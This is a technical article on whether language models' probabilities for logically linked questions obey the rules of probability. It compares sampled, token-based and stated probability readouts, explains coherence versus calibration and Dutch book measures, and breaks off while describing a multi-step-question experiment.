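# Do language models' answer probabilities on logically linked questions obey the rules of probability?

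## Three ways to read a probability from a language model

A large language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece at random according to weights it computes from the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Because the choice is random, a model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and the share of times it gives a particular answer behaves in some ways like a probability. Researchers use that share, and two other numbers they can get from a model, to estimate how much to trust an answer.

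Someone who assigns a 70% probability to the statement that Canberra is the capital of Australia must assign 30% to the statement being false. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Whether a language model's probabilities for logically linked questions are coherent depends first on the method used to extract them, called a readout. Three readouts are in common use, and they can give very different values for the same question.

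### Strings and meanings

A model works with tokens, which are words or word-pieces, often three or four characters long. Given a text x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply s, made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, is therefore a product:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, x)

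A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the model's sampled output varies. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 end up with 0.84 and 0.16. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time.

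P(s | x) is the probability of a particular string of characters, but most claims can be written as many different strings. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. The model names Paris 90% of the time, though no single string has a probability above 0.5. For the same reason, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) treats token probabilities as uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim rather than over the claim itself.

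Length is a further problem because each additional token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so a long correct answer can score below a short wrong one. A common fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the penalty for length. However, the scores of all possible replies then no longer sum to 1, so they are not strictly probabilities.

We want the probability of a meaning, which Kuhn and colleagues define as the sum of P(s | x) over every string s that has that meaning. For "Paris" in the example, this is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Nobody can list all the strings, so in practice researchers estimate the sum by sampling.

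### The three readouts

Suppose a model gets the question "What is the capital of Australia?" 16 times, in 16 separate conversations. Eleven replies name Canberra, in various wordings; four name Sydney and one names Melbourne. (The figures are hypothetical.)

**Answer-class probability.** An answer class is a group of replies to one question that mean the same thing, and its probability is its share of the replies. Canberra gets 11/16, or 0.69, Sydney gets 0.25 and Melbourne 0.06. The hard part is grouping the replies. Kuhn and colleagues put two replies in one class if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because the word "Canberra" alone entails nothing. A small language model trained to recognise entailment makes the comparisons. If two replies each mean the same as a third, they also mean the same as each other, so the model need only compare each new reply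 with one member of each existing class. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

The alternative is to instruct a general-purpose model, called a judge, to sort the replies. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) show the judge the question, one reply and the list of labels in use so far, and the judge either picks a label or creates a new one. They take 16 replies per question at temperature 0.5 and discard refusals and replies that were cut off at the length limit, so the denominator can be smaller than 16. For example, if eight replies decline to answer and eight name Canberra, Canberra gets a probability of 1.

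Grouping answers requires deciding how fine the classes should be. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The procedure put them in separate classes and so treated them as disagreeing, though a human reader would probably see no disagreement. Splitting an answer across classes in this way lowers the probability assigned to it, and merging it with a different answer raises that probability.

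**Token probability.** Instead of sampling, one can ask "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and look up the probability the model gives to "yes" as the first token of its reply. A variant has the model check an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false; they called the resulting number P(True). Matta and colleagues normalize it:

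P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If the model puts 0.72 on "True", 0.08 on "False" and the rest on other tokens, the normalized probability of "True" is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Paraphrases are mostly no longer a problem, because the only two admissible replies are each one token long. But the model now judges a proposed answer instead of producing one, and its judgment depends on what else is in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged short answers considerably better when the prompt also listed several other answers sampled from the model.

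**Stated probability.** The model can also write out a probability. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to put a confidence such as "61%" or "medium" after its answers to arithmetic problems. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) prompted chat models for a figure without special training. Matta and colleagues do the same: after each reply, they ask the model for the probability that its guess is correct and use the number between 0 and 1 that it gives. In the Canberra example, it might be 0.95. This method needs no access to the model's internals, which many commercial providers restrict. But it assumes that the model can report on its own reliability, and because the number is generated text, it is sensitive to the prompt.

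The same model gives Canberra a probability of 0.69, 0.90 or 0.95 depending on the method, and none of these measurements is wrong. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report a real and more extreme case in *Inside-Out*. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open Google model, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, so the right answer is Volvo Buses, or just Volvo, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

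| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating the string | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 |

When the model answers the question itself, it writes "BMW" about 75% of the time. When it checks the four answers one by one, it accepts all of them, including answers that cannot be right together. "Volvo Buses" rises from last place to a tie for first.

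Even when the method of reading a probability stays the same, the result can change greatly with the surrounding text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each model's answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The score was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. It averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. The ranking of the answers changed too. The AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one (0.5 is guessing), rose from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, the change of context reversed whether token scores or stated probabilities were the better guide to correctness. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. Linked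 questions necessarily differ in wording, so in a test of coherence, some of the difference between their token probabilities may come from the wording alone.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, complicate the choice further because the working has usually settled the answer by the time the model gives it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) treats the probability of the answer token as a small part of the model's uncertainty, most of which lies in the course the reasoning took. Sampling whole replies should capture that larger part, but it is a rather inefficient way to predict errors. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), agreement between two samples reached an AUROC of 0.705 in mathematics, while a stated probability from one sample reached 0.713.

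### What grouping by meaning was for

Kuhn and colleagues introduced answer classes to predict when a model would be wrong. They used the class probabilities to compute an entropy, which measures how widely the replies scatter over different meanings. In the Paris example, it falls from 0.94 to 0.33 once "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Farquhar and colleagues developed the idea in *Nature* as a way to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed may change the answer. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Across 30 combinations of model and task, entropy over meanings predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True).

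One version of their method, for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, uses only the share of replies in each class, which is the answer-class probability. It did about as well as the full version. This is good evidence that variation among replies carries information about error, but weaker evidence that the shares are degrees of belief. AUROC depends only on the order in which a method ranks the questions, so squaring or halving every score would not change it, whereas coherence depends on the actual values.

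Consistent mistakes also affect the two purposes differently. If a model answers "Sydney" 16 times out of 16, Sydney gets an answer-class probability of 1, and an error detector based on scatter does not flag the mistake. Farquhar acknowledged when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work that the method does not catch consistent mistakes. As a measure of belief, though, the 1 may be accurate, since people are often certain of false things.

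### Generated answers and credences

Matta and colleagues separate the two quantities that this use of sampling tends to run together. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, between 0 and 1. To define it for a model, they imagine a set of possible worlds, in each of which every question has exactly one correct answer class, and a single probability distribution P over those worlds. For a question x and an answer class y,

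c(x, y) = P(the correct answer to x is y)

g(x, y) = P(a sampled reply to x falls in class y)

The uncertainty in c is about the world, while the randomness in g comes from the software that draws the tokens. One can estimate g as closely as one likes by sampling more, but c cannot be observed. Matta and colleagues use c, the credence a coherent believer would have, as a standard for judging a model's actual output, without assuming that the model has such a credence.

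An assumption they call sampling faithfulness connects the two: at the temperature in use, g(x, y) = c(x, y) for every question x and class y. They point out that much of the work on agreement among samples relies on this assumption without stating it.

There are good reasons to doubt that g = c holds in general. Suppose a quiz contestant is 70% sure of Canberra and scores a point for each right answer. The contestant should say "Canberra" every time, so g is 1 while c is 0.7. Matta and colleagues themselves note that a rational agent with this kind of payoff gives the answer in which it has the highest credence. An agent for which g = c would instead spread its answers in proportion to its beliefs, and would score fewer points on average. Training that rewards good replies pushes models towards the contestant's policy. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect in models trained with reinforcement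 learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from human preferences between replies. These models concentrated probability on the favoured options. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the overconfidence on the three evaluations they tried. But temperature is also a separate problem for g = c, because changing it changes g and presumably not what the model believes, so the two can generally be equal at one temperature at most.

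Answers can also scatter when there is no uncertainty about what is correct. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. Someone who knows all 74 of them can give a different one each time. Matta and colleagues exclude such questions by assuming a single correct class, which is reasonable for "What is the capital of Australia?" but less so for many of the questions people ask.

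The most direct evidence against sampling faithfulness comes from Gekhman and colleagues. They drew 1,000 replies to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to judge whether an answer is correct. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. "Volvo Buses" is one such answer. For these questions g is practically zero, while the model's activations contain information that favours the right answer. How much this tells us about c depends on whether one counts the probe's ranking as the model's belief. The probe learned from labelled examples, and its scores are not strictly credences. Still, these cases make it hard to maintain that the sampled shares contain all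 the information the model has about the question.

However, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect g to be informative in base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Suppose that, on the questions where a model gives its most common answer class a share of 70%, that class is right only 60% of the time. Then the model would predict text better if it shifted some probability away from that class on all such questions. Training should already have made such a simple improvement, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Part of the argument is a theorem and part is conjecture, but the prediction held up in more than 650 experiments with 50 replies per question at temperature 1. In base models that answered directly, shares closely matched accuracy, regardless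 of model size. Models with further training as assistants were often overconfident.

Written-out reasoning also broke the match. On grade-school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but won only a weak plurality, so its share surprisingly understated its accuracy. Agreement can also overstate accuracy. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which one reasoning model scored 1.000 for agreement on a wrong answer and another scored 0.535 on the right one. That measure resamples from points partway through the reasoning, so it is related to the answer-class probability but not identical to it. The paper suggests that agreement can reflect how reproducible a line of reasoning is, and that a simple misreading of a question may be more reproducible than a careful solution.

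If a model's sampled shares on linked questions violate the rules of probability, then either the model has no coherent credences or the shares do not equal its credences. Matta and colleagues hold that this distinction makes no practical difference, since the shares cannot be used as probabilities in either case. That seems right for someone deciding when to trust an answer, but the distinction matters for someone asking what the model believes.

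### Coherence and calibration

Most research on these readouts is about calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct, and likewise for every other probability. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration, which is easy to mistake for coherence.

Matta and colleagues show the gap with a forecaster that always gives the same number. If a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right and the forecaster assigns 0.40 to every answer, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the answers are correct. But its probabilities don't distinguish the answers the model knows from its guesses. The forecaster is also incoherent, because it assigns 0.40 to each of five mutually exclusive answers to the same question, for a total of 2 when the maximum is 1.

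Calibration also depends on both the forecaster and the set of questions. If we keep only the 600 questions that the model got wrong, the same forecaster is off by 0.40 on every one. Splitting a benchmark by topic or difficulty can reveal similar errors, so a forecaster with a good calibration score on the whole benchmark may still be poorly calibrated on parts of it.

A forecaster can also be coherent but wrong. If it gives Sydney a probability of 1 and every other city 0, and answers all related questions to match, it breaks no rule of probability, even though Sydney is the wrong answer. Checking calibration requires the correct answers, but coherence can be checked without them, using a second question with a known logical link to the first.

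Answer-class probabilities are partly coherent by construction. The shares for one question sum to 1 because they are fractions of the same set of replies. But "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" are different prompts, and the model computes a separate distribution for each. Nothing in the sampling procedure makes the share of "Canberra" replies to the first question equal the share of "yes" replies to the second, so any agreement has to come from what the model has learned.

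## What probability theory requires of linked questions

The constraints on linked questions all come from treating the answers as claims about one world. In the possible-worlds setup of Matta and colleagues, a statement's probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. The same set of worlds applies even when two questions are asked in separate conversations, so someone who gives rain a 30% chance cannot coherently give "rain and cold" a 40% chance, even if a different person asks.

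A probability therefore belongs to a set of worlds, so two descriptions of the same set must get the same probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose someone money whatever happens, and also checks this requirement, which it calls extensionality. If a model assigns its numbers to descriptions instead of sets of worlds, the axioms of probability don't constrain them. All the requirements in this section assume that neither of two linked questions gives the model information that the other lacks.

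### Negations and yes/no questions

The answer-class shares for a single question sum to 1 by construction, so Matta and colleagues treat that sum as a baseline rather than a success of sampling. Shares from a program that named cities at random would also sum to 1. Normalized token probabilities for "True" and "False" sum to 1 for any one prompt, but the P(True) values for rival answers don't have to, as the Volvo example showed.

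In every possible world, exactly one of a statement A and its negation is true, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. This rule is called complementarity. For sampled answers to satisfy it, the share of "yes" replies to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and the share of "yes" replies to "Is it false that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" must sum to 1. Nothing guarantees that they will, because the two questions are separate prompts. The "yes" and "no" shares for a single prompt sum to 1 trivially.

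"Which city is not the capital of Australia?" has many right answers, and someone certain of Canberra can say "Sydney" one day and "Perth" the next, so the question is not the negation of "Which city is the capital?" *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) gives an example in which a model assigns Paris 0.8, Marseille 0.05 and Toulouse 0.15 as the capital of France. "The capital is not Paris" must then have probability 0.2, "not Marseille" 0.95 and "not Toulouse" 0.85, for a total of 2. With n candidates, n − 1 of the negated statements are true whichever candidate is the capital, so their probabilities sum to n − 1. The shares of replies to "Which city is not the capital?" sum to 1, so with three or more candidates they cannot match these probabilities. A model could answer "Marseille" half the time and "Toulouse" half the time without breaking any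 rule of probability.

An open question and a yes/no question about one of its answers are strictly linked. "Canberra", in reply to "What is the capital of Australia?", makes the same claim as "yes" in reply to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", so the two must have equal probabilities. If several answer classes imply the statement in the yes/no question, their shares add up. For example, if half the replies about BSkyB's digital launch give "1998" and another 30% give "1 October 1998", then "Did the service launch in 1998?" should get "yes" 80% of the time. If we ask a yes/no question about every possible answer, the "yes" shares must also sum to 1, but sampling doesn't enforce any of these rules.

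All of these rules apply to credences. Sampled shares have to follow them only under sampling faithfulness, and a coherent believer who chooses answers another way can give shares that break them badly. Suppose the quiz contestant, who always gives the likeliest answer, has credences of 0.40 in Canberra, 0.35 in Sydney and 0.25 in Melbourne. Asked for the capital, the contestant says "Canberra" every time, a share of 1. Asked whether Canberra is the capital, the contestant says "no" every time, because "no" has a credence of 0.60, so the share of "yes" is 0. The two shares differ by the largest possible amount, even though the contestant's credences are coherent.

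Unless there is an exact tie, the same contestant always passes a negation test, because either the statement or its negation has a credence above 0.5, and the contestant says "yes" to that one and "no" to the other. Passing such a test with shares of 0 and 1 is therefore rather weak evidence that the shares measure credences.

### Conjunctions and entailments

Whenever A and B are both true, A is true, so a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. This is a case of monotonicity, the rule that a statement cannot be more probable than anything it entails. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests chains of six events, each contained in the next, and records a violation whenever a model gives a smaller event a higher probability than a larger one.

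A conjunction also has a minimum probability, which is easier to overlook. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use the weather as an example:

P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) = P(warm or rainy) ≤ 1

P(warm and rainy) is at least P(warm) + P(rainy) − 1. If "warm" has probability 0.7 and "rainy" 0.6, "warm and rainy" can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The product, 0.42, is right only if warmth and rain are independent. A test that used the product as the correct answer for every pair of statements would penalize coherent answers.

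Checking the minimum can expose incoherence that comparing the probability of both with that of each part misses. Probabilities of 0.8 for "warm", 0.8 for "rainy" and 0.3 for both satisfy monotonicity, but they imply a probability of 1.3 for "warm or rainy". The quiz contestant can also break this rule with coherent beliefs. With credences of 0.7 in "warm", 0.7 in "rainy" and 0.49 in both, the contestant answers "yes", "yes" and "no". The shares of "yes" answers are then 1, 1 and 0, which are impossible as probabilities.

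### Questions with several steps

Take the question "What currency does the country where René Magritte was born use?" Answering it involves an intermediate answer Z, the country, and a final answer Y, the currency. In each world Z has exactly one value, so we can sort the worlds in which Y = y by their value of Z and add up the groups:

P(Y = y) = Σ_z P(Z = z and Y = y) = Σ_z P(Z = z) × P(Y = y | Z = z)

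Suppose a model gives the correct country, Belgium, a probability of 0.6, France 0.3 and Switzerland 0.1, and gives each country's actual currency a probability of 1. The probability of the euro must then be 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, of which Belgium contributes 0.6. Since no term in the sum can be negative, the term for the correct intermediate answer is a lower bound on the final answer's probability, and the two are equal only if no wrong intermediate answer leads to the same final answer. Matta and colleagues instead equate a correct final answer with getting both steps right, which leaves out the 0.3 contributed by France.

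The sum is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest. The sum can exceed the conditional probability for the correct intermediate answer. If the model is split evenly between Belgium and France, and gives the euro a probability of 0.8 for Belgium and 1 for France, it should give the euro 0.9 on the full question. Telling the model that the country is Belgium would lower its confidence in the euro to 0.8, which is consistent with the rules of probability.

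Asking the second question alone may not give the conditional probability that the formula needs. "What currency does Belgium use?" does not mention Magritte, so the answer reflects the model's probabilities for Belgium's currency without the condition that Magritte was born there. The difference is negligible for currencies, but it could matter for a question about the nationality of the composer of a famous Italian opera. Learning that a little-known person wrote the opera is evidence that the person was Italian, so asking about that person's nationality without mentioning the opera could produce a lower share for "Italian" than the formula needs. Including the first step in the prompt for the second avoids the problem.

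### Questions asked backwards

The converse of "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Which country has Canberra as its capital?" If the relation is one-to-one, meaning that each country has one capital and each capital belongs to one country, then answering "Canberra" to the first question states the same fact as answering "Australia" to the second, so the two answers must have the same probability.

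However, the reversed question gives away that Canberra is a capital. A model may waver between Canberra and Sydney when asked for Australia's capital, yet know perfectly well that Canberra is in Australia. On being told that Canberra is the capital of some country, it should say "Australia" every time. In symbols, the share for the reversed question should be

P(Canberra is the capital of Australia) / P(Canberra is the capital of some country)

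The denominator is at most 1, so the reversed question's share must be at least as large as the forward question's, assuming the model assigns probability 1 to Australia having a capital. For example, a forward share of 0.69 and a reversed share of 1 can be coherent, but a reversed share below 0.69 would be incoherent. The two shares must be equal if the reversed question allows "no country" as an answer, or if both versions are yes/no questions.

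When one of two linked open questions has many right answers, their answer probabilities constrain each other far less. A model can answer "Australia" every time to "In which country is Perth?" and "Perth" only 5% of the time to "Name a city in Australia", because it can also name other cities. But it should still answer "yes" to "Is Perth a city in Australia?" as often as it answers "Australia" to the question about Perth's country.

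Converse conditionals are weaker still. The probability of clouds given rain and the probability of rain given clouds are different quantities, tied together only by Bayes' rule:

P(rain | clouds) × P(clouds) = P(clouds | rain) × P(rain)

If it never rains without clouds, and the probability of rain is 0.3 and that of clouds is 0.6, then the probability of rain given clouds is 0.5. If we don't know the probabilities of rain and clouds, then the probability of rain given clouds and the probability of clouds given rain can have any two positive values, since rain and clouds could both be rare. We could only rule out that exactly one of these conditional probabilities is zero.

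### Dutch books as a measure of incoherence

Shares from a finite number of replies will rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so a test needs to measure how large a violation is. One measure is the amount that someone betting on those probabilities would be certain to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. This person would pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and the same for a bet that returns a dollar if it is false. The person considers each bet fair, but together they cost $1.02 and return exactly $1, a loss of 2 cents whether or not the statement is true.

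Bruno de Finetti proved that gamblers can guarantee a profit against a bookmaker if and only if the bookmaker's prices are incoherent. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) traces the theorem to his work of 1931. *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (Flaminio, 2021) states a version in which a bookmaker sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a finite number of events, and gamblers may bet for or against each event at that price. The gamblers have no way to guarantee a profit if and only if some probability distribution gives every event a probability equal to its price.

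One direction of the proof assumes that such a distribution exists. Every bet then has an expected profit of zero under it, and so does every combination of bets. A combination with zero expected profit cannot make money in all possible worlds. The other direction treats the prices as a point in space and the coherent sets of prices as a solid body. If the point lies outside the body, a plane separates them, and the coefficients in the plane's equation are the stakes of a Dutch book.

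Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure, which they apply to models' forecasts of stock returns. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if the event happens in world j and 0 otherwise. A bet of stake bᵢ costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens; a negative stake is a bet against it. The measure is the largest profit that someone betting against the model can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1, ignoring their signs:

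max over stakes b with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over worlds j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured as the largest gap for any single event.

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6. The probabilities sum to 1.3, so a bettor bets against both, with a stake of 0.5 on each. The bettor collects 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 and pays out 0.5, because exactly one of the two is true, which guarantees a profit of 0.15. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.15 below the model's original probability.

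In simple cases like this, the profit is the size of the violation divided by the number of events in the rule. In a real example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the neighbouring range and 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. The combined figure is 0.0334 higher than the sum of the other two. The rule involves three events, so the profit is a third of that, about 0.011. The same calculation gives the following profits for hypothetical violations.

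| Link | Probabilities | Size of violation | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and negation | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Open question and yes/no question | 0.69, 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Conjunction and one of its parts | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Two parts and a conjunction below its minimum | 0.80, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Three mutually exclusive answers | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

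A violation of 0.30 gives a profit of 0.15 on a negation pair but only 0.10 when it is spread over three events. So a lower average profit on conjunctions than on negations would not show that a model handles conjunctions better.

The guaranteed profit also depends on how stakes are limited, so two studies can report different profits for identical answers. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger (2015) proved that when each bet has its own limit, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest total change that would make the probabilities coherent. With a limit of 1 on each bet, the pair 0.7 and 0.6 yields 0.30 instead of 0.15.

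For multi-step questions, the bets can come in two rounds, before and after somebody reveals the intermediate answer. Coherence requires the model's probability before the reveal to equal the average of the probabilities it would have after each possible answer, which is the sum over intermediate answers again. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the most a bettor can be sure of winning when the two differ. If D is the largest difference between the direct and averaged probabilities for any event, that maximum is a fraction D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. In the Magritte example, if the model gives the euro 0.7 when asked the full question but its answers to the steps imply 0.9, D is 0.2 and the sure loss is a sixth of its wealth.

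The Dutch book argument assumes a link between degrees of belief and betting odds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and language models do not normally bet. Another reason to care about coherence involves no bets. Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues about proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimizes on average by reporting honest probabilities. Under any such rule, some coherent correction of an incoherent forecast scores better whatever the outcome. With squared error, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation get a penalty of 0.45 if the statement is true and 0.65 if it is false. The corrected pair, 0.55 and 0.45, gets 0.405 and 0.605. The correction lowers the penalty by 0.045 either way, a small gain that requires no knowledge of the right answer.

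### Larger sets of events

A model's probabilities can be consistent for every pair of events but inconsistent for the whole set. Suppose that a model answers "yes" half the time to each of three questions: whether Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne is the capital of Australia. Any two of these shares are compatible because they sum to 1, but all three sum to 1.5, which is too high because at most one of the cities can be the capital. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) addresses this with a series of measures that let the bettor combine bets on at most two statements, then three, and so on. In the capital-city example, the bettor makes no profit with two statements and 0.17 with three. For the same reason, Andrews and Sarkar's measure never falls when a researcher adds events, so a low value may just reflect a short list of questions.

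Hess and Levine work out which checks suffice for any list of events. They represent each possible world by a list of ones and zeros that records which events happen in it. For "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", the four kinds of day are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A set of probabilities is coherent if and only if it is a weighted average of these points, with weights that sum to 1. Geometrically, the four points are the corners of a tetrahedron, and the coherent probabilities fill it. Each of its four faces gives one inequality:

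- P(warm and rainy) ≥ 0
- P(warm and rainy) ≤ P(warm)
- P(warm and rainy) ≤ P(rainy)
- P(warm) + P(rainy) ≤ 1 + P(warm and rainy)

Each inequality also corresponds to a combination of bets whose payout is never negative, so its price must not be negative either. For example, a bet on "warm" together with a bet against "warm and rainy" pays out only on warm, dry days. Hess and Levine prove that the necessary checks are exactly the combinations for which no other available combination pays nothing in all the same worlds and at least one other. The requirement that P(warm) be at least zero is not on the list because a warm day is either rainy or dry, so the requirement follows from two of the others. With n logically independent statements there are 2ⁿ kinds of world, so the number of corners grows quickly. For a moderate list of statements, a computer can still find the nearest coherent set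 without writing out every inequality.

The nearest coherent set depends on the measure of distance. Hess and Levine take three events, exactly one of which must occur, with estimates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. A correction based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, gives 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89. Reversing the roles of the estimates and the corrected values in the divergence gives 0.04, 0.30 and 0.66. Hess and Levine prove that if each estimate is a share of independent trials, and each term is weighted by its number of trials, the reversed version gives the coherent set under which the observed shares are most likely. It therefore suits answers sampled separately for each question particularly well.

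These divergences also give more weight to errors near 0 and 1, whereas the guaranteed profit does not. The pairs 0.52 and 0.50, and 0.98 and 0.04, both sum to 1.02 and yield a profit of 0.01, but the second pair is about nine times as incoherent by the Kullback–Leibler measure. Language models often produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the choice of measure could change which model or readout looks more coherent.

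### Whether probabilities over strings can be coherent

Asher and Bhar argue that language models must violate complementarity, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. A model spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible strings. If it gives any probability to other strings, "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is not Paris" together get less than 1.

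They make a similar argument about logical truths. For every Q, the statement "not (Q and not Q)" must have probability 1. But the probabilities of all strings sum to 1, so at most one string can have probability 1. Logically equivalent strings can also have different probabilities.

The proof is sound for strings, but the probability of φ here is the chance that the model writes that sentence. A low value may only mean that the model is likely to write about something else, just as a person who rarely mentions Paris may still be sure that it is the capital of France. The argument is therefore a good reason not to read string probabilities as credences, but it gives little reason to think that a model's beliefs are incoherent. Asher and Bhar draw much the same distinction when they say that an ideal distribution assigns probabilities to propositions, which are what sentences express.

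Grouping strings by meaning does not solve the problem by itself. When a model continues a text freely, the probabilities of all the ways of saying that Paris is the capital and all the ways of denying it add up to less than 1 if the model might change the subject. Grouping removes the differences between equivalent strings, but probability theory also requires the class of logical truths to have a probability of 1, and models rarely write tautologies.

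Asking a question removes the obstacle. When a model is asked "Is Paris the capital of France?" and researchers discard replies that are neither "yes" nor "no", those two answers exhaust the possibilities. Asher and Bhar themselves observed this in small models trained to answer questions. The larger of these models answered simple yes/no questions with negated contexts perfectly, apparently because they treated the two answers as the only options. Logical truths also no longer compete with each other for probability, because each is the subject of its own question, and "yes" can have a probability of 1 every time.

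Open questions avoid the problem differently. If 69% of replies name Canberra, the probability that the capital is not Canberra is the combined share of all other answers, 31%, even if no reply contains the word "not". Discarding refusals is essential in both cases. With eight "yes" replies, four "no" replies and four refusals, counting all 16 gives shares of 0.50 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75 and so fall short of 1, as in Asher and Bhar's proof.

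Answer-class probabilities are therefore exempt from the proof, but only within a single question. Across the questions "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is it false that Paris is the capital of France?", a given model's probabilities may or may not satisfy complementarity, and only an experiment can show which. As a remedy, Asher and Bhar compute the probability of a negated statement as 1 minus that of the original. This guarantees complementarity, so the result cannot be used to test whether the model satisfies it.

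They extend their argument to chains of reasoning. They conclude that a model will eventually make a logical error, because the probability of a chain falls with its length even if every step follows logically from the ones before. But this is the probability of writing one particular chain. The probability that a reply reaches a given final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in that answer, and this sum need not fall as the chains grow longer.

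## Sampled answers to multi-step questions

Matta and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether answer-class probabilities are consistent across linked questions. Their questions come from MuSiQue, a collection in which each question combines simpler ones about facts in Wikipedia, as the question about the currency of Magritte's native country does. Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They estimated the answer-class probability from 16 replies at temperature 0.5 and call this sampling readout SliCK, a name from earlier work by Gekhman and others.

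### Design and results

For each two-step question, the test needs three numbers:

- f, the share of the most common answer to the full question
- p, the share of replies to the first step that give the correct answer
- m, the share of the most common answer to the second step, when the prompt supplies the correct first answer

Matta and colleagues expect a coherent model to satisfy two rules. They expect the product rule, f = p × m, because answering the full question correctly requires getting both steps right. They also expect monotonicity, f ≤ m, because a model that already has the correct first answer can go wrong only on the second step.

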